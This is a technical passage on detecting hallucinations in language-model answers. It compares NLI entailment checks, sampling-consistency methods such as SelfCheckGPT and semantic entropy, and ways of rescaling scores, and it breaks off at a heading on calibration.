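Chen and colleagues first tried the procedure on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that can't be answered from its passages. A question-answering model produced an answer to each of these questions. An NLI model trained on MultiNLI then rejected 78.5% of those answers by labelling them neutral or contradictory. It accepted 82.5% of the reference answers to the answerable questions.

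In one example, the question was which naval base fell to the Normans, and the proposed answer was Dyrrachium. The passage described Dyrrachium as an important naval base that "fell again to Byzantine hands". The NLI model rejected the answer even though nearly every word of the statement appeared in the passage.

These figures are respectable for a model with no training on question answering, but it still passed 21.5% of the unsupported answers and flagged 17.5% of the correct ones. The test also included no wrong answers to answerable questions, which are an important case.

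The results were worse in a broader comparison over five datasets. Chen and colleagues ranked the answers by the probability of entailment and measured the quality of the top-ranked ones. NLI models trained only on MultiNLI, or only on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, did clearly worse on average than the question-answering model's own confidence. They conclude that such models "cannot be used by themselves as effective verifiers" for question answering. This is directly relevant to checks that use bart-large-mnli without further training, since its NLI training consists of MultiNLI. The MultiNLI model did beat the question-answering model's confidence on SQuAD 2.0 and on an adversarial version of SQuAD, where small changes to the question or passage make a tempting answer wrong.

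The researchers improved the results by training an NLI model on premise-hypothesis pairs converted from 191,000 examples in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. They labelled a pair as entailment if the proposed answer was correct. The trained model ranked answers about as well as the question-answering model did, and adding the MultiNLI data improved it slightly. Combining the NLI model's probability with the question-answering model's confidence worked best. For the 20% of questions on which the system was most confident, F1 rose from 81.6 to 87.1.

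For the ablation, the researchers removed parts of the procedure and used the plain MultiNLI model. Average performance over the five datasets fell when they joined the question and answer instead of converting them, and when they used the original sentence without decontextualising it. On Natural Questions and BioASQ, however, the full passage worked better as a premise than the rewritten sentence, presumably because some of the evidence was elsewhere in the passage.

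Chen and colleagues also examined 100 errors from each of three datasets, all made by the model trained on both kinds of data. In each cell of this table, the first number is how many answers the model accepted that were labeled wrong in the dataset, and the second is how many it rejected that were labeled right.

| Cause | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty conversion | 3 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 2 / 0 |
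| Faulty decontextualisation | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 |
| NLI model wrong about the pair | 12 / 39 | 2 / 14 | 12 / 56 |
| Passage doesn't support the answer | 0 / 23 | 0 / 42 | 0 / 2 |
| Evidence elsewhere in the passage | 0 / 11 | 0 / 16 | 0 / 4 |
| Answer overlaps the reference and is acceptable | 3 / 0 | 13 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| Dataset's reference wrong or incomplete | 5 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 10 / 0 |

The NLI model misjudged the pair in 135 of the 300 cases, while errors in conversion and decontextualisation account for only 18. In another 67, the model correctly rejected an answer that was true but not supported by the passage, as with Ted Danson. TriviaQA's passages come from searches, and many contain the answer without the evidence for it. Another 49 cases count as wrong acceptances only because the dataset's reference answer was too narrow or mistaken. The published scores therefore understate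 how well the model judges support, although a user who wants to know whether an answer is true would still count the 67 rejections as false alarms.

### Passing two texts to the model

An NLI model's input has to mark where the premise ends and the hypothesis begins, and the marker varies between models. BERT uses a special separator token, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. People commonly write this token as [SEP], as Li and colleagues do in their input format. But bart-large-mnli is a BART model, and BART uses its end-of-text marker as the separator, according to Hugging Face's *BART* page.

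If software passes the letters SEP to BART as part of the text, the tokeniser should treat them like any other unfamiliar word, and the model then receives one long premise with no hypothesis. The separator is especially important in BART because, unlike BERT, it doesn't label each token as belonging to the first or second text. Li and colleagues may have used the letters only as shorthand, in which case the library could have inserted the right marker. The safe method is to pass the premise and hypothesis to the tokeniser as two separate arguments, as Facebook's *bart-large-mnli* page does.

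Errors in the input format are easy to miss because the model still returns a plausible label. In *How to use pipelines for text-pair classification (NLI)*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, a user put the sentences "This man is walking in a park" and "the man is not in the park" into a list. The software classified each sentence separately, labelling the first a contradiction (0.99) and the second an entailment (0.92). The two sentences do contradict each other, so a developer who looked only at the first result would think the code worked.

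The forum's solution is to send a dictionary with the premise under "text" and the hypothesis under "text_pair", and MindNLP's *text classification* page gives the same instruction. Even Hugging Face's official *Pipelines* guide runs an NLI model without a hypothesis. In its example, roberta-large-mnli receives only "This restaurant is awesome" and returns "neutral" with a score of 0.73.

A wrong label order can be just as hard to notice. Contradiction comes first in bart-large-mnli and last in the DeBERTa model mentioned earlier, but neutral is in the middle in both, so code written for one model and used with the other still labels neutral pairs correctly while swapping entailment and contradiction. Developers can catch this by running the model on one obvious entailment and one obvious contradiction before using it.

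### Order, length and averaging

The evidence should be the premise and the answer the hypothesis. If the source is "Canberra, a planned city, is the capital of Australia" and the answer is "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the source entails the answer. If the code swaps them, the correct result is neutral, because the answer doesn't mention planning. A check that flags any lack of entailment would then reject a correct answer for omitting a detail in the source. Contradiction is less affected in principle, because if one statement rules out another, the second also rules out the first. A trained model may still score the two orders differently.

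Length limits can remove the evidence before the model processes it. BART accepts at most 1,024 tokens by default, and the 64-token limit that Li and colleagues set would truncate most source passages. The example code for bart-large-mnli shortens only the premise, so the whole answer is kept. But if the relevant sentence is near the end of a long document, the model will probably label a correct answer neutral and miss the contradiction in a false one.

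Splitting a long answer into sentences makes a single false one easier to find. Suppose an answer has four sentences, with contradiction scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.95 and 0.04. The maximum is 0.95 and the mean is 0.26, so a check that uses the mean could easily miss the error. But using the maximum makes false alarms more likely for long answers. If each correct sentence has a 5% chance of a false alarm and these chances are independent, a correct answer with ten sentences has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

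The same choice arises when there are several source passages. If one passage entails a sentence with probability 0.95 and four unrelated passages each score 0.02, the mean is about 0.21. The maximum is more sensible here because one supporting passage is enough. For contradiction, taking the maximum is riskier, since a model that treats both texts as describing the same event may give an unrelated passage a high score.

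Sentences can also lose information when software separates them. On its own, "It has been the capital for over a century" could be about any capital. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) report in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* that separating pronouns from the names they refer to leads to false contradictions, and call this the main bottleneck of their system.

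Splitting text into even smaller claims can produce claims that omit the error. *FACTOID* (Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a generated sentence in which President Obama declares that the United States will not send troops to Ukraine, a position the source attributes to Joe Biden. The source supports the smaller claim that the country will not send troops, but that claim leaves out the speaker, which is the part the generated sentence got wrong.

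### Dropping the neutral class

Code for bart-large-mnli often discards the neutral class. Facebook presents the model mainly as a tool for sorting texts by topic, with the text as the premise and a sentence such as "This text is about politics." as the hypothesis. The example code removes the neutral logit and applies softmax to the entailment and contradiction logits, so those two probabilities always sum to 1.

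A hallucination check that reuses this code can flag an answer as hallucinated when the result is uninformative. Suppose the logits are 0 for entailment, 4 for neutral and 1 for contradiction. Their exponentials are 1, 54.60 and 2.72.

| Class | Three classes | Neutral removed |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Neutral | 0.94 | – |
| Contradiction | 0.05 | 0.73 |

The model gives "neutral" a probability of 94%, but the contradiction score rises from 0.05 to 0.73. After the neutral class is gone, the score depends only on the difference between the other two logits:

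contradiction score = 1 / (1 + e^(entailment logit − contradiction logit))

Changing the neutral logit from 4 to 40 would not change the result. This is particularly harmful when the question is the premise, because nearly every answer should then be neutral, and the difference between the entailment and contradiction logits may be mostly noise.

Adjusting the threshold doesn't correct for removing the neutral class, because the removal also changes how pairs rank by contradiction score. If a second pair has logits of 3 for entailment, 0 for neutral and 3 for contradiction, its contradiction score is 0.49 with three classes and 0.50 with two. It ranks well above the first pair with three classes but below it with two. The choice makes little difference when the source clearly supports or contradicts the answer. Logits of −2, 0 and 5, for example, give contradiction scores above 0.99 either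 way.

Li and colleagues state that they took the contradiction probability from all three classes, so this error does not explain their results.

### Contradiction, lack of entailment and the difference

A check can use C, 1 − E or C − E as its risk score, where C is the probability of contradiction and E is the probability of entailment. This table uses invented probabilities to compare the three scores for an answer that the source supports, doesn't mention or contradicts.

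| Source | E | Neutral | C | 1 − E | C − E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the answer | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.94 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Contradicts it | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

If the source neither supports nor contradicts an answer, the contradiction probability C is about as low as for a supported answer, and 1 − E, where E is the entailment probability, is about as high as for a contradicted one. Only the difference between C and E places such an answer in the middle. The choice between C and 1 − E therefore depends on whether an unsupported answer counts as a hallucination.

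When the premise should contain everything in the answer, lack of entailment is the natural measure to use. Fallah, Gooran and colleagues tested this in *SLPL SHROOM at SemEval2024 Task 06* (2024) on the competition data for translation, paraphrasing and definitions. They used the human-written text as the premise, or the original input for paraphrases. On validation data, the entailment probability worked better than the contradiction or neutral probability. With a DeBERTa model, it reached an accuracy of about 78% on both parts of the trial data, compared with 71% and 66% for the cosine between LaBSE embeddings.

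That result does not hold for short reference answers. The entailment test by Valjakka and colleagues, described above, rejected most of the correct answers because they contained details missing from the reference. Correct answers to questions often add such details, which is seldom necessary in a correct translation.

A low entailment score also does not show whether a hypothesis contradicts the premise or is just not supported by it. Yang and Huang tested two hypotheses against the premise "I am a dog". "I am a cat", which contradicts the premise, had a consistency score of 0.023, and "You are a cat", which is about someone else, had a score of 0.022. A three-class model can in principle separate these cases by their contradiction scores.

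Sometimes a contradiction score misses a falsehood because the source doesn't contradict it. A figure in *FACTOID* shows a conventional NLI model giving the Obama sentence a 99% probability of being neutral, which Rawte and colleagues present as a failure. The label is defensible under the definition of NLI, because Biden's taking a position doesn't imply that Obama never took it. The model would need information about who was president at the time to detect the error. Checking for lack of entailment would flag the sentence without that information, but it would also flag true statements that the source doesn't include.

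### A contrastive score for separate claims

Oukelmoun and colleagues combine entailment and contradiction in a system called HallDetect. A small language model first splits the answer into claims. The software then divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 chunks from single sentences or short passages up to the whole document. A DeBERTa model tests each claim c against every chunk k, and the score is

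Score(c) = maxₖ E(k, c) − maxₖ C(k, c)

The two maxima can come from different chunks. The score is close to 1 for a well-supported claim, close to −1 for a contradicted one, and close to 0 if every chunk is neutral. Using chunks of different sizes helps because some evidence fits in a sentence and some needs a longer passage.

The system computes the whole answer's risk score as 1 minus the geometric mean of the claim scores. Three claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05 have a geometric mean of 0.33, so the risk is 0.67. If any claim scores zero or less, the system sets the risk to 1.

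This rule can give nearly identical answers very different risk scores. Suppose an answer has twenty claims, nineteen of which score 0.9. If the last scores 0.001, the risk is only 0.36, which is below the system's fixed threshold of 0.5, so the answer passes. If it scores −0.001, the risk is 1. Both values mean that the source neither supports nor contradicts the claim, and noise in the NLI model could produce either. Oukelmoun and colleagues intend scores near zero to distinguish unsupported claims from contradicted ones, but the risk score for the whole answer largely loses this distinction.

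Taking the two maxima independently can also cause false alarms. If one chunk entails a claim with probability 0.95 and an irrelevant chunk gets a contradiction score of 0.97, the claim's score is −0.02 and the system flags the entire answer.

On a set of news summaries with human labels, HallDetect found 96% to 100% of the hallucinated summaries, depending on which language model extracted the claims. A baseline that tested the whole summary against the whole article, with 1 − E as its risk score, found only 52%, but its precision was 83%, compared with 58% to 64% for HallDetect. HallDetect had a higher F1 (0.734 to 0.771, compared with 0.638), but Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that F1 at a fixed threshold favours systems that flag a lot when hallucinations are common.

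They also note that the baseline lacks both claim splitting and chunking, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes. The risk score changed at the same time, from lack of entailment to a difference. The improvement is therefore good evidence for testing claims separately in some form, but little evidence on whether subtracting the contradiction score helps.

### Shortcuts and sensitivity to wording

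People wrote the hypotheses in MultiNLI to fit assigned labels, and negating a sentence is a quick way to contradict it. A model can therefore learn to associate words such as "not" and "never" with contradiction. Classifiers that receive only the hypotheses from SNLI or MultiNLI do much better than guessing, so the hypotheses must contain clues to the label. In a hallucination check, a true answer such as "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" could get a high contradiction score because it contains "not", even if the source supports it.

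Shared vocabulary can push a model towards entailment. In one of Chen and colleagues' error cases, the question was who "Darrell's" brother is in the television series *The Walking Dead*, a misspelling of "Daryl". The system answered "Daryl". The source describes Merle Dixon as having "a younger brother, Daryl", and the NLI model classified the statement that Daryl is Darrell's brother as entailed. The statement has the right names and relationship, but it makes Daryl his own brother. The misspelling may have contributed, so this case alone doesn't prove that overlap caused the error, and the Dyrrachium example shows that a model can reject a statement with very high overlap.

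Small changes in wording can produce the opposite error. A source stated that Henry Flagler built a railroad in Florida and that "towns grew and farmland was cultivated along the rail line". The converted answer stated that these were the results of developing Florida's railroads. Chen and colleagues considered this supported, but the NLI model rejected it. The source only implies that the railroad caused these changes, while the hypothesis says so explicitly because of how the question was worded. Converting the same answer from a differently worded question could have given a different result.

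Numbers, names, dates and places are a particular concern because changing one can make a sentence false while leaving the rest intact. Rawte and colleagues built a dataset of about two million text pairs, many of them with such changes. In one example, Twitter's plan to cut 8% of its workforce became a plan to cut 10%, 4% or 2%. They report that a model they trained for the task was 40% more accurate than conventional NLI methods across the four kinds of error.

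Part of that advantage may arise because the model trained on the same kinds of artificial changes used to make the dataset. Some of the altered sentences are also implausible on their own, such as one that describes the Jefferson administration stopping a child-abduction alert programme in October 2013. A classifier could learn to reject such a sentence without comparing it with a source. The dataset is better evidence of which changes NLI models need to detect than of how often they miss them.

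### Evidence in several passages

If the software tests an answer against each passage separately and takes the highest entailment score, it can reject a correct answer whose evidence is spread across several passages. Yang and Huang illustrate this with the hypothesis that the capital of a country is City A.

| Premise | Score |
|---|---|
| City A is a capital city. | 0.030 |
| City A is a city of the country. | 0.117 |
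| Both sentences together | 0.632 |

The example also shows the danger of combining passages, because the two sentences don't entail the hypothesis. Sydney is a capital city, but of the state of New South Wales, and it is in Australia. By the same inference, the model would classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as entailed. A more convincing case for combining passages is a question about the previous role of football club Tianjin Quanjian's manager. One passage identified the manager as Fabio Cannavaro, and another described Cannavaro as a former captain. The answer "Captain" scored at most 0.115 against any single passage and 0.842 after the software joined the two.

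Joining every retrieved passage would often exceed the input limit, so Yang and Huang join only those likely to belong together:

1. Split the documents into chunks and embed each one with MiniLM.
2. Connect two chunks if the distance between their embeddings is no greater than the average distance.
3. Find the shortest path between every pair of chunks, and count how often each connection lies on one.
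4. Merge the chunks on either side of the most-used connections first, up to 1,024 tokens per group.
5. Test the answer against each group with an NLI model, and average the entailment scores, giving more weight to groups that a separate model rates as relevant.

Embeddings make sense here because topical similarity is a reasonable guide to which passages to combine, even though it can't show whether the answer is true.

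Yang and Huang tested the method on questions that require two documents to answer, each paired with either the correct answer or a false one written by a language model. The table shows accuracy on the hardest group, where the false answers combine true facts incorrectly. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| NLI model | Parameters | Alone | With grouped passages |
|---|---|---|---|
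| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.06 billion | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| nli-roberta-base | 0.1 billion | 50.2% | 66.9% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.3 billion | 54.7% | 78.3% |
| AlignScore-Large | 0.4 billion | 49.9% | 70.6% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | about 1 billion | 78.3% | 85.0% |
| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 81.1% | 80.2% |

Without grouping, the small models did little better than guessing, while the two largest did well. Difficulty with evidence spread across passages is therefore a limitation of small NLI models, which keep the compute for these checks low, rather than of entailment testing in general. The whole system with HHEM has about 0.5 billion parameters and took 85 milliseconds per answer, compared with 280 for TrueTeacher.

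Removing the grouping step from the HHEM version lowered its accuracy on this group from 82.7% to 63.1%, so the grouping accounts for most of the gain. But the benefit depends on the data. On HaluEval, which doesn't focus on questions that need two documents, the same system reached only 58.1%, and replacing HHEM with the much larger MiniCheck gave 58.0%.

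## Comparing several answers to the same question

When a chatbot answers from its training alone, there is no source document to use as the premise of an entailment test. The chatbot's other answers to the same question can serve as the premise instead, because made-up answers tend to contradict each other.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this idea into a check for long answers. The version that uses an NLI model has five steps:

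1. Generate the main answer at temperature 0, a setting that removes the randomness from the choice of words.
2. Generate 20 further answers to the same prompt at temperature 1, so that wording and content can vary.
3. Split the main answer into sentences.
4. Run the NLI model on each sentence 20 times, with a different sampled answer as the premise each time and the sentence as the hypothesis.
5. Average the 20 contradiction scores.

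If 14 of 20 samples have a contradiction score of 0.95 against a sentence and the other six have 0.05, the sentence's risk is the average, 0.68. Averaging makes more sense here than with source passages, because a single sample may agree by luck.

The method also drops the neutral class, as the example code for bart-large-mnli does, so details that the samples don't mention get unreliable scores. This is a risk with long answers, because 20 short biographies of the same person won't all cover the same facts.

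Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote about subjects from WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies. People labelled the 1,908 sentences and found 27% accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely invented. *CheckEmbed* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2024) lists a correlation of 0.74 between the NLI version's scores for whole passages and the human ratings. A version that compares the same kind of samples with BERTScore reached 0.57. These results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3 is several generations old and invented everything in many of the passages, which is the easiest case for a method that looks for disagreement.

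### Scoring a short answer as a whole

A short answer doesn't need splitting. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, define two simple scores for an answer y and m sampled answers y₁ to yₘ. In both, a higher value means more agreement. The first is the *non-contradiction probability*, which runs the NLI model in both directions:

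NCP = 1 − (1/m) Σⱼ [C(y, yⱼ) + C(yⱼ, y)] / 2

Here C(a, b) is the contradiction score with a as premise and b as hypothesis. The second score is the average cosine between the answer and the samples, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

NCS = ½ + (1/2m) Σⱼ cos(y, yⱼ)

Suppose the answer is "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and the system draws three samples. The numbers are invented.

| Sample | C, answer as premise | C, sample as premise | Cosine |
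|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's capital is Sydney | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| The capital of Australia is Melbourne | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The two-way contradiction scores are 0.01, 0.97 and 0.96. They average 0.65, so the non-contradiction probability is 0.35. The cosines average 0.92, so the cosine score is 0.96. If all three samples had been like the first, the non-contradiction probability and the cosine score would both have been 0.99.

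The cosine score's narrow range is a problem because harmless differences in wording can move the score as far as a different city does. For example, the sample "It's Sydney, the large harbour city in New South Wales" would agree with the answer, but its cosine could easily be lower than the Canberra sample's.

Chauhan and colleagues mainly study how to combine such scores, but they also report how well the best single score did with ten samples per question. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.85 for two Gemini 2.5 models and two GPT-4o models. On DROP, where the model answers questions about a passage, it was only 0.64 to 0.72. They picked the best score using the test data, so these figures are somewhat inflated. Even so, asking again can provide information that the model's word probabilities lack. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, the best score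 based on the probabilities of a single answer reached 0.54, compared with 0.85 for the best agreement score.

### The question as shared context

The samples in the table are full sentences, but models often reply with just a name, such as "Paris", which gives an NLI model too little context to judge entailment. *Semantic entropy*, a method from *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), solves this by putting the question before each answer. The NLI model then compares "What is the capital of France? Paris" with "What is the capital of France? It is Paris", and each can entail the other.

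Unlike in the MetaQA test, the question appears on both sides here, so any difference between the two texts comes from the answers.

Methods based on embeddings also add the question to each answer, but this pushes all the cosines towards 1. If the question takes up eight tokens and the answer one, most of what the encoder averages is identical in every text. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats two answers as equivalent only if their cosine is above about 0.95. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* also strips punctuation from the answers before encoding them, which is harmless for names but would turn "1.5" into "15".

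### Groups of answers and their entropy

Semantic entropy sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if the NLI model says that each entails the other. In a hand check of 300 generations, this test was right in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation. The score is the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ P(group) log P(group)

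The original method adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in each group. A simpler version just counts the answers, so it also works when a company's interface returns only text. Suppose ten answers to the question about Australia contain six for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

−(0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.3 × log 0.3 + 0.1 × log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

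The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers were in one group, and log 10, or 2.30, if each were in its own group. Chauhan and colleagues convert the entropy to a confidence score by dividing it by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.61 in the example.

The entropy describes the whole set of answers, so it is 0.90 whether the user received "Canberra" or "Melbourne". The non-contradiction probability differs between the two because it compares the samples with one particular answer. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, call these two kinds of score *global* and *local*. They measure global uncertainty by the volume that the answers span in embedding space, and use a separate local score to select the most typical answer. A global score is enough to decide whether to answer at all, but choosing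 between the answers requires a local score.

Requiring entailment in both directions can separate answers that agree, for instance when one adds a harmless detail. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two accurate descriptions of heating ice that fail the test because they present the information in a different order.

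Abdaljalil and colleagues show how this affects the groups, using six answers to the question of which planet is third from the sun. Three answers were Earth, two were Saturn and one was Mars. The NLI test produced five groups instead of three. It separated "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" from "The answer is Saturn", because the second sentence doesn't mention Earth. The entropy is 1.01 with three groups and 1.56 with five, so more than a third of the apparent uncertainty comes from wording.

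### Entailment or embeddings for the comparison

Embeddings avoid the many NLI passes needed to compare every pair of answers. Comparing the samples only with the main answer, as the non-contradiction probability does, also reduces the number of passes. With ten samples and one main answer, checking both directions takes 20 passes instead of 110.

Using embeddings instead of NLI saves relatively little computation, because the large model still has to write the samples. *Semantic Uncertainty* notes that one NLI comparison takes much less time than generating a single token with the main model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, likewise finds that obtaining the evidence often takes most of the computation.

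Besta and colleagues embed each whole answer and average the cosine similarities between the embeddings. On the GPT-3 biographies, the scores' correlations with human ratings were 0.67 to 0.74, depending on the encoder, and the calculation was more than 30 times faster than SelfCheckGPT with NLI. The best encoder had a slightly higher rank correlation than NLI (0.76 compared with 0.74), but it has about seven billion parameters. Whole-answer vectors are less suited to finding a single false detail. When the researchers had a model insert between one and ten factual mistakes into summaries of legal texts, the scores became clearly lower only after more than five mistakes, although one mistake was enough in scientific descriptions.

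A more elaborate use of embeddings keeps the differences between answers graded instead of sorting them into groups. Kernel Language Entropy, an earlier method, builds a network of answers whose links have weights based on NLI results. EGKE replaces those weights with

wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of two answers and σ, the *bandwidth*, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The remaining steps are the same in both methods. If W is the matrix of weights and D is a diagonal matrix with the row totals of W, the method computes K = exp(−0.3 × (D − W)), which describes how heat would spread through the network. It then scales K so that its eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1, and the score is −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ. Ten identical answers score 1.30, two unrelated groups of five score 2.04, and ten unrelated answers score 2.30.

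The bandwidth has to be small because the embeddings are so close together. With vectors of length 1 and a σ of 0.1, a cosine of 0.98 gives a weight of 0.14, and a cosine of 0.95 gives 0.007. With a σ of 0.7, the weights would be 0.96 and 0.90, and the network would hardly distinguish the two cases.

The EGKE paper tests the method with six models of about seven billion parameters each on five datasets. EGKE had a higher AUROC than Kernel Language Entropy in 24 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. The other six were all on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, which is consistent with encoders' weakness on numbers. EGKE beat ordinary semantic entropy in only 15 combinations, and their averages were practically equal, at 0.793 and 0.792.

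Even EGKE's lead over Kernel Language Entropy depends on the choice of σ. The researchers tried seven values on the same datasets they used for the final results and chose the best, 0.1, which was also the smallest. At 0.2, EGKE's average falls to about 0.77, the same as Kernel Language Entropy's. The experiment is good evidence that embeddings can replace NLI here without much loss, but not that they are better.

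SINdex appears to have a larger advantage. It groups the answers by cosine similarity and multiplies each group's share by the average cosine within the group before computing the entropy. The average is undefined for a group with one answer, so the software has to fill in a value. SINdex had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, for example 0.833 versus 0.739 for Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions. It was also 60 times faster with 200 answers per question, though few systems would generate that many.

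However, Abdaljalil and colleagues labelled the answers in this test with the same encoder and threshold that SINdex uses to group them. They counted an answer as correct if its MiniLM embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the reference answer. Santilli and colleagues warn about this kind of shared bias. If a model phrases its answers in varied or wordy ways, the encoder will tend to put them in separate groups and also mark them as wrong. In the EGKE experiment, which included three of the same models and all four datasets, embeddings had no such lead over semantic entropy.

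*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared groups made by an LLM, an NLI model and an embedding method with groups made by a person. Here too, no method was best on every measure. Work on the embedding approach continues. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), for example, groups answers by embedding distance and then, like the original method, weights the groups by the model's probabilities.

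### The same mistake every time

All these methods measure how much a model's answers vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore claims to detect only *confabulations*, wrong answers that the model produces arbitrarily. These methods can miss a mistake that the model has learned, because it can recur in every sample.

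*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes asking GPT-3.5 whether 3691 is a prime number. 3691 is prime, but the model repeatedly answered that it wasn't, usually claiming it was divisible by 7 and 13. When the researchers reworded the question as "Is the number 3691 prime?", the model answered yes. Their method therefore asks ten rephrased versions of the question. It compares question-answer pairs instead of answers alone, because "yes" to one wording can mean the same as "no" to another.

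On a set of questions about prime numbers, comparing repeated answers to the original question gave an AUROC of 0.659, and rephrasing the question raised it to 0.994. On questions about whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, rephrasing raised the AUROC from 0.561 to 0.997. Without rephrasing, the check caught 48% of the false answers about primes and 30% of those about senators with GPT-3.5, but 38% and 18% with GPT-4, the stronger model.

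The near-perfect scores for rephrasing probably overstate its value. Every number in the test was prime, so the right answer was always yes, and the right answer to every senator question was no. If rephrasing just makes the model more likely to say yes about primes, the check will score well even though the model hasn't tested whether any of the numbers are prime. The improvement was smaller on open-ended questions, from 0.742 to 0.813 on HotpotQA and from 0.705 to 0.772 on Natural Questions.

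Researchers can also test consistency by making the model begin its answer differently. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3 each question again, with the answer starting with words such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Between 83% and 90% of the correct answers stayed the same, but so did 33% to 48% of the wrong ones. On HotpotQA, about 35% of the original answers were correct, compared with about 57% of those that stayed the same after "It must be". Agreement was therefore informative, but many of the answers that stayed the same were still wrong.

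*Too Consistent to Detect* measures the problem for newer models. It counts an error as self-consistent if all 15 samples have the same meaning as the model's original answer. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since the researchers selected self-consistent errors with the same kind of entailment test that semantic entropy uses. The results for other methods, which also did worse on these errors, are more informative. Probes trained on the model's hidden states lost 0.06 to 0.18 in AUROC, which suggests that a repeated mistake also looks more like knowledge in those states than a varied one does.

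Different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The paper therefore gives the answer to a second model and trains a probe on that model's hidden states as well as the original's. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the probe on its own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding Llama-3.1-70B raised this to 0.879, but a probe on the larger model's hidden states alone reached 0.874, so most of the gain came from that model being a better judge. The result with Llama-3.2-3B is better evidence that using a different model helps in itself. A probe on its hidden states alone reached 0.813, slightly below the original model's score, but combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.845.

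## From raw scores to a decision

The checks described so far produce scores, but the software around the model has to show each answer, withhold it or pass it to a person. To turn the scores into that decision, developers often rescale them, average them over sentences or samples, and compare the result with a threshold. Some of these steps unintentionally change which answers look most suspect, while others can only change the numbers.

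### Rescaling and sharpening

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. A strictly increasing transformation of the scores preserves that ranking, so it doesn't change the AUROC.

In their MetaQA test, Li and colleagues processed the NLI contradiction scores by a rule that amplifies values above 0.5 and compresses values below it. They don't print the function, but this one fits the description:

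f(p) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

The sharpening function turns 0.7 into 0.84 and 0.3 into 0.16. The scores become more extreme, but the answers stay in the same order, so the function could not have improved the AUROC of 0.504 on Qwen2.5-7B. It does change which answers a fixed threshold flags. A threshold of 0.6 on the sharpened scores flags the same answers as a threshold of 0.55 on the raw scores.

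Other functions that fit the description would erase differences between scores. If the software multiplied every score above 0.5 by 1.5 and capped the result at 1, all answers with raw scores above 0.67 would end up with the same score of 1.

Sharpening can also reorder answers if it comes before averaging. Suppose two answers have two sentences each, and the check averages the sentence scores.

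| Sentence scores | Average | After sharpening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.20 | 0.59 | 1.00 and 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 0.58 and 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.66 and 0.66 | 0.66 |

The first answer is slightly more suspect before sharpening and clearly less suspect after it. Sharpening pushes each sentence's score towards 0 or 1, so the average becomes more like the share of sentences above 0.5, which is a poor measure for an answer with one almost certain contradiction. The same can happen when a check averages over sampled answers. A check that takes the maximum avoids this, because the highest sentence score remains the highest after any increasing transformation.

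Clipping replaces scores outside a range with the nearest limit, which permanently loses the differences between scores moved to the same limit. Li and colleagues clip one of their other baselines, the model's average word confidence, to between 0.2 and 0.95. If a developer applied this range to the ten answers about capitals in the first section, the risk scores for Nairobi (0.15) and Paris (0.08) would both rise to 0.20 and tie with the false answer "Auckland". AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so the total would fall from 19 to 18 out of 25 pairs, and the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.72. Clipping can also raise the AUROC if the pairs it ties were in the wrong order, but that would be luck, so it isn't a reason to clip.

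### Calibration

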